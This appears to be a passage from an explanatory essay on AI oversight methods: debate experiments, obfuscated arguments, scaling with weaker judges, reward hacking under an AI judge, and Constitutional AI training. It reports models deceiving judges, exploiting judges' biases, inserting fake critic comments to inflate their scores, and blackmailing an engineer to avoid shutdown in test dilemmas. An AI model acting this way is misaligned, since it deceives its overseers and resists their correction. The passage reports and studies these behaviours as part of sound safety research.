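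*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems compete to convince a human judge. Suppose one argues for a bus network and the other for a rail line. The bus debater points out that the rail budget omits a tunnel, and the rail debater replies that the trains could use an old one. The bus debater then cites the page of a survey that shows the old tunnel is too narrow, and the judge has to check only that page. Each debater is rewarded for winning, so training should favour answers that survive an expert opponent's objections. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

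The central assumption of debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debate ends when neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The verdict is close to a considered preference, provided that true statements sway the judge more than misleading ones. But a debate follows a single line of argument, so one wrong ruling at the end can decide the question, and debaters have an incentive to seek such rulings. If a judge is wrong about 1% of statements, and a debater can steer the debate towards any of 100 statements, there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them.

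### What judges gain from a debate

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that received only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it classified 59.4% of digits correctly. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels to support their claims, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them.

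In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar test in ordinary language. Two AI debaters argued for different answers to a question about a short story. The debaters had read the story but the judge had not, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. AI judges scored 76% with debate and 48% without.

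Some of that gain comes from the information gap, because quotations from a hidden story give the judge facts that careful thought could not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind. They report that when there was no information gap, AI judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly. That result is more relevant to the raters in the worked example, who missed the mistake even though they had the whole answer in front of them.

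Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. Consultancy is closer than debate to ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues against the answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate.

Debate has also helped people judge claims they already had views about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy in assessing factual claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. The gains were similar for people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who doubted it. A lone adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among those who accepted the consensus.

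Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, choosing participants so that about half started with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50%. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but people who merely guessed again between the two options would also have improved, from 41% to 50%. Judging by the percentages, only 92 people took part in this condition, so the final accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the best result, 65.3%.

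AI judges benefited less from debate. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of a small Google model, Gemma-3-4b, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of one model discussed their verdicts, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. Adding judges that share the same weaknesses may therefore help little.

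Debaters can also exploit weaknesses in human judgment. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided about 62% of the time with a debater whose case used a cognitive bias. Only 13 of 194 written explanations alluded to the bias, and the judges who wrote those 13 sided with that debater about as often as the others did. Of the eight judges who based their verdicts on inconsistencies in a debater's story, two chose the debater who used the bias. That is encouraging, but eight judges are too few to establish that looking for inconsistencies protects against the bias.

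### Arguments too long to check

Irving and colleagues proved that debate could, in theory, let a judge who can check only short steps decide some questions whose full arguments have exponentially many steps. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which the work an honest debater must do grows polynomially instead of exponentially.

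Experiments with human debaters exposed another problem. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. Suppose the case for the rail line has 200 steps and one is false. The bus debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step fails, and a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the false one.

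Judges can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number whose prime factors nobody has found. An honest debater can use a mathematical test to show that the factors exist, while a dishonest one can claim that there are none below some value X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but knowing which would help the honest debater find the factors. The dishonest debater can also say that some unidentified step in the honest proof is wrong.

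The problem matters most when an AI system has learned something from experience that it can't explain in short steps, as an engineer may sense that a tunnel plan will fail. Barnes and Christiano think it may limit amplification as well as debate, since both rely on breaking a question into pieces. A 2025 protocol called prover-estimator debate reduces the problem by letting an honest debater win with about as much computation as the opponent, but only under certain stability assumptions. Roughly, the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in how likely each step seems.

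Even a perfect set of rules depends on the people who answer the final questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models those people as giving partly random answers to questions asked during a debate. Repeating a question can filter out the randomness, but the debate must also give safe results when people are systematically wrong.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

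If AI systems keep improving, the gap in ability between them and their human judges will grow. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight changes with that gap in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, finding hidden flaws in code, and a simulated conflict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but that success fell in all of them as the overseen system became stronger. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where a stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91%, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% in each of the other games. These figures come from models of particular games, so they are better evidence of the trend than of the success rate for real raters.

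Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate also improves training. A language model wrote solutions to mathematical problems, and a weaker model judged them without access to the answers. As training went on, the judge's scores rose while the solutions became less accurate. The first model had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and eventually did so in almost every solution.

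The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic as well, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues had an AI judge compare pairs of solutions to mathematical tasks, as raters compare responses in RLHF. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, and the judge's choices depended on features other than correctness. Human raters may have different weaknesses from an AI judge, however.

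The critic found weaknesses in the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. It was told to confirm correct solutions but still learned to look for trivial objections, because its reward came from winning. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

### Questions without an answer key

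Most of these experiments use questions about stories, scientific facts or mathematics because researchers can check the answers. The results show that debate can sometimes correct false beliefs, which is part of reaching a considered preference, but not that it leads people to better judgments about what matters.

In the transit example, suppose the rail line would save 4,000 commuters 10 minutes a day, and the buses would save 500 night workers an hour a day. The rail line would save 40,000 minutes a day and the buses 30,000. If a minute saved for a night worker matters 1.5 times as much, the buses' savings are equivalent to 45,000 minutes, more than the rail line's. A debate might establish how many people each option would serve and how much time they would save, but the choice would still depend on how much weight the judge gives to night workers' time.

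Debaters could also argue about that weight. One might describe a nurse's journey home, and the other might point to the far larger number of commuters. If the judge then changes the weight, the nurse's story may have informed them or only stirred their sympathy. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective domains an AI judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones. Irving and colleagues had similar doubts about whether debate would talk people out of mistaken moral views. They suggest choosing questions on which people's unaided answers tend to show a known bias, then checking whether longer debates reduce it. That would measure progress without a full set of correct answers, though someone would have to identify the bias first.

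Weighing evidence is difficult even when the values are clear. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success and people judge it with systematic errors. A post on the same research, with the same title, argues that recursive reward modelling and debate may fail on such tasks because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose five reports each double the odds that the rail line is better. Together they multiply the odds by 32 if they are independent, but only by 2 if all five repeat the same passenger forecast. A judge who approves each report separately could still end up badly overconfident.

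Researchers could test whether a verdict about values is stable, for example by having the stronger debater argue each side in turn. If the judges side with the stronger debater both times, their choices reflect skill at persuasion. If they choose the same position both times, the difference in debating skill is less likely to have decided the verdict, but the judges may still share a bias.

### From written principles to a trained model

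In Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in December 2022, written principles replace people's ratings of harmfulness. First, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, an AI judge compares pairs of answers using similar principles, and developers train a preference model on its choices. They then use the preference model for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. In the original version, people still rated answers for helpfulness.

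The method changes whose choices the preference model converges on. In the worked example, a principle that puts accuracy before style would favour the correct answer even though most raters chose the wrong one. But the AI judge would have to detect the mistake and apply the principle as intended.

Anthropic has since written a longer constitution for its model Claude and studied whether explaining the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing examples of it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

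| Additional training | Approximate amount of data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

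The advice data showed users facing dilemmas, but training on it improved behaviour when the AI system faced them itself. The model trained on it also did better on a broader test of misaligned behaviour than the models trained on the test-like dilemmas. To create the data, Claude rewrote each draft reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered much more than the topic.

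In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, which reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They also tried choosing the training examples of good behaviour with Anthropic's preference model, but this worked less well than using an AI judge with written instructions, probably because the preference model was a poor guide to such situations. They attribute Claude's original misbehaviour largely to gaps in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. If they are right, the main problem was that the ratings didn't cover situations like these, not that raters had rewarded blackmail.

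Other results are less encouraging about how far such training carries over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about AI systems before its final stages of training. On realistic tests of chats and agents, the model scored about the same whether the documents described aligned or misaligned systems. Kutasov and colleagues also found limits to training directly on dilemmas like those in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations very different from those dilemmas.

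OpenAI's result doesn't contradict the gains from Anthropic's documents and stories, because the companies used different models, texts and tests. Some training on principles carries over well, but developers can't yet assume that theirs will. The dilemmas involve conduct that almost everyone condemns, such as blackmail and framing someone for a crime, so they test whether a model applies a clear standard in a new situation. They are much weaker evidence about values on which thoughtful people disagree.

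### Whether a text escapes the raters

Written principles have advantages over ratings. Their authors can spend months on a difficult question that a rater would have minutes to answer, consult experts and revise their work, so the principles may come closer to considered preferences. Anyone can read a published principle and object to it, whereas the standard implicit in 100,000 ratings is hard to identify, let alone dispute. If the authors discover that a principle favours flattery, they can correct it once and have an AI judge relabel all the data.

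But people write the principles too, and there are far fewer writers than raters, so their individual errors are less likely to cancel out. The impossibility theorem also applies to what they write. A sentence in a constitution may express its author's values, a mistaken belief about what the sentence will do, or a compromise with colleagues, and training on the text alone can't separate these.

The text also leaves much to interpretation. Suppose a constitution requires respect for people's autonomy and concern for their long-term wellbeing, and a user asks for reassurance about a plan to cut off a sibling. Both principles apply, and the text may not settle how to weigh them. The model has to fill the gap with what it has learned from human writing and any earlier ratings, including the habits that the text was supposed to replace. Explaining the reasons behind each principle, as Kutasov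 and colleagues do, should narrow the range of interpretations, but whoever writes the constitution still has to recognise when the model has misinterpreted it.

If the AI judge is better than the raters at finding factual errors, principles can therefore free a model from the raters' limits on such questions. On contested values, principles shift the decision from the raters to the people who write them. In terms of Coyne's roles for raters, a company's constitution works mainly as extension, because it applies the designers' judgment to more cases. Writing it carefully does not give the designers the authority to decide for everyone else. In 2023 Anthropic drew up an experimental constitution with contributions from about 1,000 Americans. A process like that can make the choice of principles more legitimate, but the participants may still share mistaken beliefs, and a model must still interpret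 what they wrote.
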